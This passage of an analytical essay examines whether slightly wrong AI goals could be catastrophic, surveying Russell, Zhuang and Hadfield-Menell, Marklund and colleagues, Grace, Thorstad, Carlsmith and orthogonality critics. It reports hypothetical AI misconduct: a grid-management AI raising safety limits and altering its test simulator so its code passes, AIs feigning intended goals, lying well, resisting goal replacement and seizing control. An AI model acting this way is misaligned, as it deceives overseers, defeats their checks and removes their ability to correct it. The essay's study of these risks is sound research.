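A superintelligence might be dangerous even if its goals were not strange. Developers might give it a goal very close to the good one they intended, and the small error might still lead to disaster if the machine pursued that goal hard enough. Such a goal is a near miss. Someone who thinks paperclip maximizers are impossible, or who expects training on human writing to produce roughly human values, can still worry about near misses. The argument relies on only a small part of the orthogonality thesis, which is that a superintelligence could keep a slightly wrong goal.

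### King Midas and the missing variable

Like Heylighen, the AI researcher Stuart Russell compares a badly instructed AI to King Midas, whose golden touch left him unable to eat. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Russell calls the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective "the old King Midas problem". In the article's example, a household robot has to make a high-protein dinner with no meat in the house. It cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value.

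*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) gives a more mathematical explanation. When a machine optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The robot treats the cat as an ingredient because its objective covers protein and taste but not the cat's life.

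Russell is right to hedge with "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that the claim isn't obviously true of every objective. A machine that has to push something to an unusually high or low value will probably disturb other things, but it may not if an ordinary value is good enough. For example, a robot that has to make as much dinner as possible has a reason to cook the cat, while one that only has to make dinner for four doesn't if it finds a chicken in the fridge.

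In 2009, Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that leaving just one human value out of an AI's goals might be enough to make the future nearly worthless. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants feelings that people enjoy, such as those of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done either. A third has every human value except that it doesn't value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one consciously enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible.

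Yudkowsky also argues that a value missing from an AI's goals would not develop later. Exploring is useful, but he thinks most machines would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found, without getting bored. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution happened to give humans, and if no powerful agent had it, nothing would bring it back. He expects a future cut off from human values to be dull, though he would be happy with a galactic civilization whose pleasures and markets he couldn't understand.

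Yudkowsky writes, "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though he says more than one possible blow would. People sometimes misread the essay as saying that any error would be fatal. In each of his three examples, the mind completely lacks some value, so he doesn't show that the future would be worthless if a machine disliked repetition slightly less than we do.

### Splitting one unit of resources

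Suppose an AI controls one unit of resources and spends an amount *h* on human welfare and the rest, *t* = 1 − *h*, on something people don't care about. Three goals that look almost equally flawed would lead it to choose very different values of *h*.

Suppose first that the AI maximizes *U* = *h* + (1 + *e*)*t*, where *e* is a small number. Since *h* and *t* add up to 1, *U* equals 1 + *et*. If *e* is even slightly above zero, the AI spends everything on *t* and people get nothing, while if *e* is slightly below zero, people get everything. Changing *e* from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore turns the best outcome into the worst. But a small error has this effect only when *h* and *t* have nearly equal weights. If developers wanted *t* to count half as much as *h*, and the AI gave it a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, people would still get everything.

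Now suppose the AI's goal has diminishing returns, so that each extra bit of welfare is worth less than the last, as in *U* = ln *h* + *e* ln *t*. The AI does best when it would gain nothing by moving a few resources from one use to the other. This happens when 1/*h* = *e*/*t*, which gives *h* = 1/(1 + *e*). If *e* is 0.05, people get about 95% of the resources. Even if *e* is 1, so that the AI cares as much about the pointless thing as about human welfare, people get half.

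Finally, suppose the AI's goal leaves out *h*, so that *U* = *e* ln *t*. People then get nothing, even if *e* is one in a million. Diminishing returns don't help them, because the AI can always gain a little more by taking whatever they have left.

The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky's example of boredom. Suppose people have four equally important values, including variety, and each has diminishing returns of this kind. Ideally each would get a quarter of the resources. An AI that gives variety 10% too little weight will spend about 23% on it and nearly 26% on each of the others. By people's own standards, this is only as bad as losing about 0.1% of the resources. An AI that leaves variety out will spend nothing on it, and in this model no amount of the other three can make up for that. Both AIs have three of the four weights right, so both could be called near misses.

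### A theorem about what the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned Russell's remark into a theorem. In its model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot changes the world to pursue a goal that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot eventually settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. The proof is that otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in its goal.

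Their main example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and the designers reward it only for revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources toward these two, the total may at first rise all the way to 20, so the early results would please anyone judging the system by them. But the system keeps shifting resources, and if none of the four can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

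In this version people end up somewhat worse off, but not catastrophically so. To show that the harm can be arbitrarily large, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions. The first is roughly that any extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for people. This holds, for example, if people have diminishing returns from each attribute and the costs meet reasonable assumptions. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough to cause such harm, since some, like the color of the office walls, could take their worst possible value without affecting anyone much.

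Diminishing returns therefore help people only when the AI's own goal has them. In the calculation with ln *h*, the AI's goal included human welfare and gave each unit of it more weight as it became scarce. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people may care a great deal about the last bit of some attribute even though the robot's goal gives it no weight.

They also prove that this outcome can be avoided in two ways. If the robot could leave every attribute outside its goal unchanged, then any improvement by its own standard could also be an improvement for people. This would be hard to arrange, because the list of those attributes is presumably long and nobody knows all of it. Alternatively, people could replace the goal at regular intervals, each time listing whatever matters most at that moment. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people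 can react, or interfere with their attempts to give it a new goal. A superintelligence beyond human control might violate all three conditions. So the theorem supports a claim of catastrophe only together with the premise that people can't correct the machine in time.

### How much a safe goal would have to contain

In March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published a more ambitious result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about their preferences developers would have to give an AI to make its goal safe. They consider only "consequentialist" goals, which score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. The developers give the AI a fixed approximation of what they want, either written in code or learned from data. The AI knows how its environment works and does whatever it expects to score best.

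Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal will rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between these two outcomes. In their model, random or simple behavior is safe, and causing a catastrophe takes great competence.

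The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe goal must contain:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, one takes the average chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and *p* is the highest of these averages. *D* grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome. If *s* is the score an outcome needs to count as safe, and *v* is a small number that reflects how well people do when an AI pursues a random goal, then

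*D* = *s* log<sub>2</sub>(*s*/*v*) + (1 − *s*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *s*)/(1 − *v*))

The 1/*p* is needed because the AI may be unable to achieve any given safe outcome. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, developers need to list about a million before they can expect the AI to find one it can achieve.

For example, if *s* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, a safe goal must then contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That isn't prohibitive, since developers train language models on far more text. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying just one possible future of the system might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of these futures. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes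 being extraordinarily rare as well as hard to attain.

The theorem also makes a strong assumption about learning, that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. An AI that learned that one blackout was bad would learn nothing about whether a blackout that started a second later was bad. The authors acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which the AI generalizes perfectly within groups of outcomes but not at all between them. They think generalizing within groups is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all.

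That may be true of narrow groups, but it is doubtful for broad ones. Suppose one group contains every future in which the electricity stays on and nobody gets hurt. An AI could almost always bring about *some* future in that group. If it could do so nine times in ten, the multiplier 1/*p* would fall from a billion to about 1.1. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how well an AI can generalize about what people want, so the theorem is most persuasive to someone who is already pessimistic.

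Even so, the paper has a good example of how an ordinary goal can go wrong. An AI runs the software for an energy grid, and the company rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading gets too high. The AI raises the limits, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A serious blackout becomes much more likely. Developers could easily add a rule against each trick once they knew about it, but there may be too many possible tricks to list in advance.

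Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information in it can be useful if something limits how hard the AI optimizes. An AI that is too weak achieves nothing and one that is too strong causes a catastrophe, but one in between can be better than no AI. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective the AI industry now produces, but they note that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then stop changing it. Such a system isn't explicitly optimizing anything when in use, and they leave the question of whether it would act as if it were to later work.

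### Whether training leaves things out

Both theorems would be less worrying if training rarely produced the fatal kind of error. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that Yudkowsky's examples are the wrong ones to think about. Human faces could be called fragile in the same way as human values, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. But software that learns to generate faces from photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Grace thinks that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, one people make when they try to write down human values from memory, which seemed closer to the plan in 2009. A system that learns from a lot of data will tend to get many things slightly wrong instead.

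Grace also points out that people's values differ somewhat, and probably still would after a lot of reflection. If an AI's values fell within the range of human values, people would have no more reason to fear it than a future that other humans controlled. So someone who predicts disaster has to show that developers can't get an AI's values close enough to human values, not just that they can't align it perfectly. Nobody knows how close that is. Grace can't think of a small difference that would be catastrophic. She wonders whether it would be a slightly different idea of justice, or a little more weight on satisfaction relative to joy.

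One answer is that small differences between people might become enormous if someone acted on them without limit. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar brains, similar ways of thinking and even the same blogs. But if they could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it so that nobody could suffer. This is a good reason to doubt that all human values are safe to optimize. It also fits the calculation above, because negative utilitarians give happiness no weight at all, rather than slightly too little.

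Grace's comparison has another problem, which is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful AI searches for whatever scores highest. Marklund and colleagues cite a study showing that neural networks will classify some images with high confidence even though people can't recognize anything in them. A network can be right about nearly every ordinary photograph and still be badly wrong about an image designed to score high. If an AI learned human values equally well and then searched for the future that best satisfied them, it might likewise find one that scores high but that people wouldn't value. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about an AI that does typical things than about one that searches for extremes.

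Grace has some reason to expect the milder sort of AI. If strong optimization turns slight errors into very bad results, it will also cause smaller accidents long before it can destroy the world. Customers won't like those accidents, so companies have an incentive to build systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. Similarly, employers often prefer a worker who follows the rules to one who promotes the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. Grace doesn't expect this incentive to produce the ideal amount of caution, since some of the harm will fall on people other than the customers.

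She also makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goal its developers want. Its real goal could be almost anything. That would be a serious danger, but the goal wouldn't be just slightly wrong, so anyone who relies on this case is again arguing that training can produce arbitrary goals.

The word "close" is ambiguous here too, because two goals can be close by one measure and far apart by another. A list of human values that omits boredom might match the full list in 99 entries out of 100. The two lists are close if that means having nearly the same entries, but not if it means leading to similar futures. An argument fails if it claims that developers will probably get close in one sense and that close goals can be disastrous in the other.

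### Green tea and what it would take to outweigh humanity

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the word "misaligned". An AI that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would technically be misaligned. Flaws like that wouldn't be surprising in future AIs, but nobody would expect them to lead an AI to wipe out humanity. Thorstad thinks catastrophe would require much worse misalignment, and he describes two possibilities. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI thinks some ways of taking power away from humans are much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of taking power away from humans.

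Suppose an AI ought to count the loss of human control as −1,000. With catastrophic underweighting, the AI might count this loss as only −1, and would take control to gain 2 points of anything else. With rapid swamping, it might correctly count the loss as −1,000, but still take control because it expects to gain a million points from what it could do afterward.

An AI that slightly overvalues green tea could still be dangerous. Suppose it gives each cup 0.001 points more than it should, with no limit on how many cups count. A billion extra cups would then be worth a million points too many, and an AI that could arrange for people to drink them might find it worthwhile to take control, keep everyone alive and make them drink tea. If tea could never add more than 10 points in total, no amount of it would make taking control worthwhile. The danger therefore depends on whether the extra value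 has a ceiling and how much of it the AI could produce. Thorstad's definition of rapid swamping allows for this, but his example makes it easy to miss.

Thorstad is right that defenders of the risk argument have to show that training will produce flaws this severe. He grants that some errors will occur and escape detection, but sees no good argument that they will become this severe. In a scenario he discusses from Russell's 2019 book, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumors in order to test its drugs. Like Goertzel, Thorstad thinks such stories apply mainly to goals that programmers write in code, and he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would understand its instructions so poorly. When he described the situation to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone,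 it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

GPT-4o's answer weakens the literal King Midas story, in which the trouble comes from a wish being granted exactly as worded. But the answer is only weak evidence of what an AI would do to pursue a goal of its own, as is the sensible factory plan that Heylighen expects from a language model.

### Safe behavior without perfect values

In November 2025, shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith accepted one of the most pessimistic claims in this debate but rejected the usual conclusion. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he grants that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right, and optimizes for them extremely hard, the resulting world will be roughly worthless. He also thinks that if AIs built with current methods develop long-term goals, those goals probably won't be exactly right. But he thinks developers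 need AIs that follow instructions safely, not an AI they would trust to run the universe, and he believes this lower standard leaves much more room for error.

Carlsmith's proposal relies on motives that apply to actions instead of long-term results. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible might lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow, while an AI that simply refused to lie would tell the truth today even if it knew this would lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith thinks an AI should treat instructions the same way, rejecting any action that violates them even if obeying now leads to its shutdown and it never obeys another instruction. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to such motives, because it covers only goals that score outcomes.

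The AI that maximizes *h* + (1 + *e*)*t* would leave people with nothing. If it also refused to use more than the 1% of resources that people had assigned to it, it would waste that 1% on *t*, but people would keep the other 99%, however large *e* is. Without such a refusal, even an AI with good values could be a problem. One that maximized ln *h* + 0.05 ln *t* would leave people 95% of everything, but it might first take control of the world to divide it up. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI with perfect long-term values would have much the same reasons to take over as a flawed one, though people might like the results.

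Carlsmith thinks an AI's motives for refusing to seize power can be quite alien, as long as it refuses in every situation where it actually gets the chance. Similarly, image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they sometimes make mistakes that no human would make. The AI may even have some desire for power, as long as its aversion to the methods or its fear of failure is stronger. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for a superintelligence, so that the slightest desire would be enough. He considers this a poor assumption about the less powerful AIs that he hopes will help make later ones safe.

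Carlsmith describes several serious difficulties with the proposal. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money, and a rule against breaking the law will get in the way. A capable AI might look for the nearest strategy that the rule doesn't forbid. In the example above, it might persuade people to assign it more than 1%. Alien motives also make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations, and developers have to get this right the first time a mistake could be catastrophic. Carlsmith says that relying on strange AIs smarter than us to turn down power seems "extremely dangerous". So on his approach, a near miss can still be fatal if the AI's rules fail to forbid a dangerous strategy, though its long-term values could be wrong in many ways without causing a disaster.

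Developers might also limit the damage by training an AI to meet many separate requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The car's exact position on a wide, empty road matters little, but such roads are common, so imitating drivers more closely there improves its overall score. That score could therefore rise even as the car gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. They propose giving each requirement its own threshold. Once the car imitates people well enough on ordinary roads, it gets no extra credit for doing so more closely, and further improvement there can't make up for collisions.

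Thresholds are a good way to stop a large gain in one respect from outweighing a loss in another. They don't help with requirements nobody thought of, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also want to test systems on requirements that weren't part of the training. They acknowledge that their method doesn't settle which requirements capture what people really want, or when an AI that meets some of them will meet the rest. The basic version of their method counts how many requirements a system fails, so a system that fails only one in a thousand scores very well, even if the one it fails is the requirement not to kill anybody.

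### Likely errors and fatal errors

The risk argument can assume that an AI's goals will be slightly wrong, which is much easier to believe than that they will be arbitrary. Thorstad and Grace both expect some errors in what AIs learn to value, and Carlsmith doubts that current methods could get an AI's long-term values exactly right. Developers don't choose goals at random, but even careful developers can still get them slightly wrong.

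Nearly everyone accepts that the first superintelligence will have some flaw in its goals, but that does little to show that disaster is likely. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 99%. If one in a hundred such flaws would be fatal in a machine that nobody could correct, the chance of a fatal flaw is about 1%. If half of them would be, it is about 50%. Proponents still have to show that training tends to produce AIs that ignore something essential, or that value something else without limit, and that nothing in their other motives will stop them from acting on that flaw.

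## The view that capability and good values go together without having to

Some people accept that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but still expect more capable AIs to have better goals. The two views are compatible, just as people of almost any height can have almost any weight, although tall people tend to be heavier.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), agrees that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant and well-read people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals that completely, so he replaces the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". His main evidence is that, historically, education has made people better at getting what they want and, he thinks, has also made them want better things, such as an end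 to slavery. He also describes the Second World War as a test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the more intelligent people.

The war is a poor test, since the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Education also acts on people who already have some capacity for sympathy, which an AI might lack. But if Aaronson is right about the effects of education, intelligence and goals aren't independent in humans, and his argument requires only such a tendency. He puts the chance that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction at about 2%.

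### Correlation, convergence and independence

Cooper, who accused effective altruists of confusing what is possible with what is likely, defines three relationships in an appendix to *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*:

- **Correlation:** an agent's general intelligence predicts its motivations.
- **Convergence:** the more intelligent an agent is, the more predictable its motivations are.
- **Independence:** intelligence and motivations have no relationship, or only a very weak one.

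Suppose half of all weak AIs want to win games and half want to please their users, while half of all strong AIs want to make money and half want to do research. Intelligence and goals are then correlated, because knowing how intelligent an AI is lets us rule out two of the four goals. But the goals don't converge, because a strong AI's goal is no easier to guess than a weak one's. If 95% of strong AIs wanted to do research, the goals would also converge.

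These definitions leave open whether the goals are good. Highly intelligent agents might tend to be friendly to humans, to do whatever is morally best, or to pursue something that is neither friendly nor moral. Cooper warns that the first two may not be the same.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that paperclip maximizers are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But it argues that when AIs improve themselves and compete, the winners will tend to converge on wanting intelligence for its own sake, an outcome humans may not survive. An AI devoted to paperclips would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and refuse any redesign that made its motives more adaptable. Rivals without these burdens might beat it.

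The burdens may be small, because a paperclip maximizer can also seek intelligence as a means to making paperclips. And if it became powerful enough before any serious rivals appeared, competition might never remove it. The essay treats this possibility as the crux, but replies that even an AI without rivals would need great intelligence to stay in control. A reader also pointed out that ants are very successful without being very clever. Someone who accepts the prediction can reject independence and still think superintelligence would be dangerous.

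Intelligence might also produce some convergence by exposing conflicts between goals. As a child, Cooper wanted to be both a paleontologist and an astronaut, until he realized that nobody could do both. A more intelligent agent would notice more conflicts and give up more goals, though it might also acquire new ones. But this process favors consistent goals whether or not they are good, and an agent that wants only paperclips has no conflict to resolve.

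### Developers who want safe AI

Cooper lists nine ways a relationship between intelligence and values could arise. He thinks the most important may be that human-compatible goals turn out to be about as easy to build as any others, and that nearly all developers prefer them because they don't want to wipe out the world. Another is that the easiest way to create advanced AI is to copy human brains or simulate evolution, which could produce familiar motives. Or perhaps an AI can't predict how people behave without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Cooper doesn't think psychopaths refute this last suggestion, because he knows of no human who has no social instincts at all.

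Some of these tendencies might be strong at first and then fade. Cooper thinks that could be enough, because if friendly AIs came first, later paperclip maximizers would have little chance of taking over.

Developers' wishes can make a bad goal less likely but not impossible, since somebody else could always wish for something different. These wishes also don't automatically make more capable systems more likely to have good goals. They have that effect if developers take more care with their most powerful systems, or if customers refuse to trust a powerful system that misbehaves.

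Developers can also only select for what they can see. They will discard an AI that lies clumsily but may keep one that lies well, and more capable AIs are probably better liars. In reply to Cooper, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that well-informed optimists are optimistic mainly because programmers are trying to build aligned AI, but he is still pessimistic himself.

### Working out what a goal means

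The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an AI might become ethical while working out what its own goal is. Even "maximize paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip 20 nanometers long counts even though it could never hold paper. If a paperclip has to be usable, the AI would have to leave some paper in the world and some people to use it. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the rest of its goal.

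But learning a final goal seems impossible. Häggström argues that an agent needs a standard for comparing goals, and that standard would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning that an agent's goals and beliefs must fit together. He thinks this requirement is substantial enough to guide the AI but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to do something similar when they figure out what they really want.

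Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future self. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who developed Parfit's case of the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

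Because an AI can copy and redesign itself, it would find no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goal. Petersen thinks it would see its makers as earlier links in the same chain and interpret its goal in light of what they wanted. It would find no sharp line between its makers and other people either, so it would try to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

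The step from descendants to makers is the weakest in Petersen's argument. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to make its descendants want them too, because then there will be more paperclips. Adopting its makers' other wishes would usually lead to fewer. Petersen can answer that the AI hasn't yet settled what its goal is, so it can't use paperclips as the standard. But then the AI needs a reason to consult its makers instead of settling the question in whatever way is easiest.

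Coherence also doesn't guarantee kindness. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula could accept that there is no deep difference between himself and other people, and torment everyone, including himself.

If Petersen's argument worked, it would refute part of the orthogonality thesis, because no superintelligence could keep a goal that was both complicated and cruel. He estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be extremely ethical. He admits that the argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to program completely, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. If a superintelligence could have a goal like that, he says, we would still be "in serious trouble". Training may be another exception, since it could give a network a complicated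 goal without the AI having to reason about what its goal should be.

### Values that tell a mind what to notice

Heylighen's claim that a single-minded AI would be overwhelmed by irrelevant possibilities rests on his broader theory, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both judging the berry bad and predicting that it may be poisonous. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. Heylighen therefore thinks that knowledge and values evolved together and that a real-world intelligence needs both.

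Heylighen applies the same idea to language models, because the words a model treats as plausible depend partly on the values of the people whose writing it learned from. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will add something like "morally wrong", and will almost certainly not add that it is a type of motor sport. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models, because they learn to give answers that are factually correct and morally acceptable.

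A mind may well need values to decide what to notice, but those values don't have to be kind. A burglar quickly spots a house's open window and missing alarm. A language model that can explain why murder is wrong can also write a convincing speech for a murderer in a novel, so it has learned to predict more than one set of values. Heylighen notes that a model's answers to different prompts may seem to imply inconsistent values. He considers this a source of flexibility, but the apparent inconsistency makes it harder to say which values the model has.

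Heylighen argues against the thesis, at least for intelligence that has to deal with the real world. Even if his argument is sound, it rules out only minds that have no values or a single rigid one. A mind with a rich and varied set of bad values could still exist. His argument better supports a correlation between capability and good values, because the human writing that makes a language model knowledgeable also teaches it familiar values. That correlation might weaken if AIs gained more of their abilities from other sources, such as practice at tasks that a computer can grade.

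### The cost of a replaceable goal

Another argument is that keeping an AI's goal separate from its abilities is inefficient. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, describes an AI with separate parts for predicting the outcomes of actions, scoring those outcomes, and searching for the plan with the best score. Its developers can give it a new goal by replacing only the scoring part. But planning every step from scratch takes an enormous amount of computing.

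Developers often avoid this computation by training a network to choose good actions directly. The network is then like a commuter who knows the way to work without a map but can't use that knowledge to get to the airport. A network trained for a single reward may not learn facts that are irrelevant to that reward, and it can't recover them if its goal changes. Millidge concludes that we shouldn't expect goals and abilities to be completely separate by default. Complete separation is one extreme of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency.

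The version of *Orthogonality is expensive* posted on LessWrong distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that people could build an AGI with any goal, and orthogonality at runtime means that a single AGI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge questions only the runtime kind. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist, so Millidge's argument does not contradict it.

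Millidge's argument doesn't favor good goals either. If someone trained an AI from the start to steal money, its skills might be just as hard to redirect toward nursing. A reader suggested that it is easy to align a chatbot with friendly conversation and hard to align it with power-seeking, but that the reverse is true of an AI trained to play games. If developers moved on to agents that plan far ahead, alignment could become harder. Another reader thought language models were good at pursuing any goal that humans would plausibly have. That range is much narrower than all possible goals, but it still includes many terrible ones. Whether the argument is reassuring therefore depends on what developers train their most capable AIs to do.

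### Understanding morality and caring about it

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are optimistic about what they call language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to make plans and carry them out. A language agent pursues a goal that someone has written in ordinary language and that people can read. It behaves much as if it had beliefs and desires, but the philosophers stress that their argument doesn't depend on whether it really has them.

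Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps with three problems: rewards that don't capture what people want, goals that generalize badly from training, and systems that nobody can interpret. They think the rise of language agents should reduce our estimate of the risk from misaligned AGI by roughly a factor of ten, for example from 20% to about 2%. This claim is about likelihood and covers only disasters that result from losing control of an AI. Kirk-Giannini emphasized that limit in a reply to Yum, who argued that even aligned AIs could help malicious people cause harm.

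A readable goal is reassuring only if the agent follows it. The underlying language model might have acquired other tendencies in training, and those would not appear in the written goal.

Thorstad cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini for the idea that language models understand morality well enough that they are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He offers his conversation with GPT-4o, which refused to give everyone tumors, as an example. The model said its goal would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently, not to create unnecessary harm", adding a limit that its instructions left out.

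Thorstad also described a game in which a simple AI, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. GPT-4o rejected that strategy because only opened chests earned points. Thorstad thinks such errors become rarer as AIs grow more capable and train in a broader range of situations. If so, greater capability would itself make an AI's goals more accurate.

The usual reply is that someone can understand morality without being motivated by it, like Dung's professor of ethics. An AI with bad goals would also have a reason to give GPT-4o's answer. Suppose all AIs with good goals and 90% of AIs with bad goals would give it. If the two kinds were equally common, the answer would raise the probability that an AI had good goals from 50% to only about 53%.

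An AI that already wants to do what people mean will be safer if it understands them better, and it won't give anyone tumors because of a misunderstanding. Good motives may also be easier to instill in an AI that already knows what harm is. But an AI with other motives could use the same understanding to hide them. So moral understanding can make good goals more likely without making bad ones impossible, and neither Thorstad nor Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need to deny the orthogonality thesis.

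### A correlation that capability does not cause

Even if more capable AIs do turn out to have better goals, their capability may not be the reason. Suppose developers build 1,000 less capable systems and 1,000 more capable ones. Half of the less capable systems are benign, compared with 90% of the more capable ones. Capability seems to make AIs better, until we look at how much effort the developers put into aligning each system:

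| Alignment effort | Less capable systems | More capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 95 of 100 benign | 855 of 900 benign |
| Light | 405 of 900 benign | 45 of 100 benign |
| Total | 500 of 1,000 benign | 900 of 1,000 benign |

Heavy effort produces a benign system 95% of the time, and light effort 45% of the time, at either level of capability. The more capable systems are benign more often only because 90% of them received heavy effort, compared with 10% of the less capable ones. Developers might well divide their effort this way, since they have more reason to be careful with a system that could do more damage.

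A very capable system would have a 45% chance of being benign if nobody worked hard on aligning it, though someone might wrongly infer from the totals alone that it would probably be benign. If competition led developers to put heavy effort into aligning only 10% of their more capable systems, the benign share of those systems would fall from 90% to 50%, and the correlation would vanish. If they put heavy effort into none of them, the share would be 45%, slightly lower than for the less capable systems.

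To find out whether capability itself matters, we would have to compare systems that received the same effort to give them good values. This is hard with real models, because companies whose models differ in capability usually also train them differently. The same effort might also achieve less with a system so capable that its developers could no longer check what it was doing. Greater capability would then make good values less likely, even if the most capable systems had the best record until that point.

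## Whether goals can be counted to yield a probability

A counting argument is an inference that an AI will probably have a certain kind of goal because there are more possible goals of that kind. For example, one might argue that most possible goals are inhuman, so an AI's goal will probably be inhuman too. Such arguments are appealing when there is little direct evidence about what an AI will want, and people who describe human minds as a tiny part of the space of possible minds often seem to be making one. The inference works only if "most goals" has a clear meaning and training produces goals in roughly the proportions that someone has counted.

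### What "most goals" could mean

Simply counting goals can't yield a probability, because there are infinitely many possible goals. For any whole number *n*, an AI might want to make exactly *n* paperclips regardless of the harm to people, or it might want to treat people well and keep exactly *n* paperclips in a drawer. Each harmful goal of the first kind can be paired with a harmless goal of the second, so neither kind is more numerous. To say that most goals are harmful, we need a measure over goals, which is a rule that gives each set of possible goals a weight.

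The simplest rule comes from the principle of indifference: if we have no reason to favor any of the possible outcomes, we should give them all the same probability. That seems right for a die, but the answer can depend on how we describe the outcomes. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. There are at least three reasonable answers:

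- **1/3:** Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If we turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point, the chord is longer than a side when the second point lands on the opposite third of the circle.
- **1/2:** Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side when the point is in the inner half of the radius.
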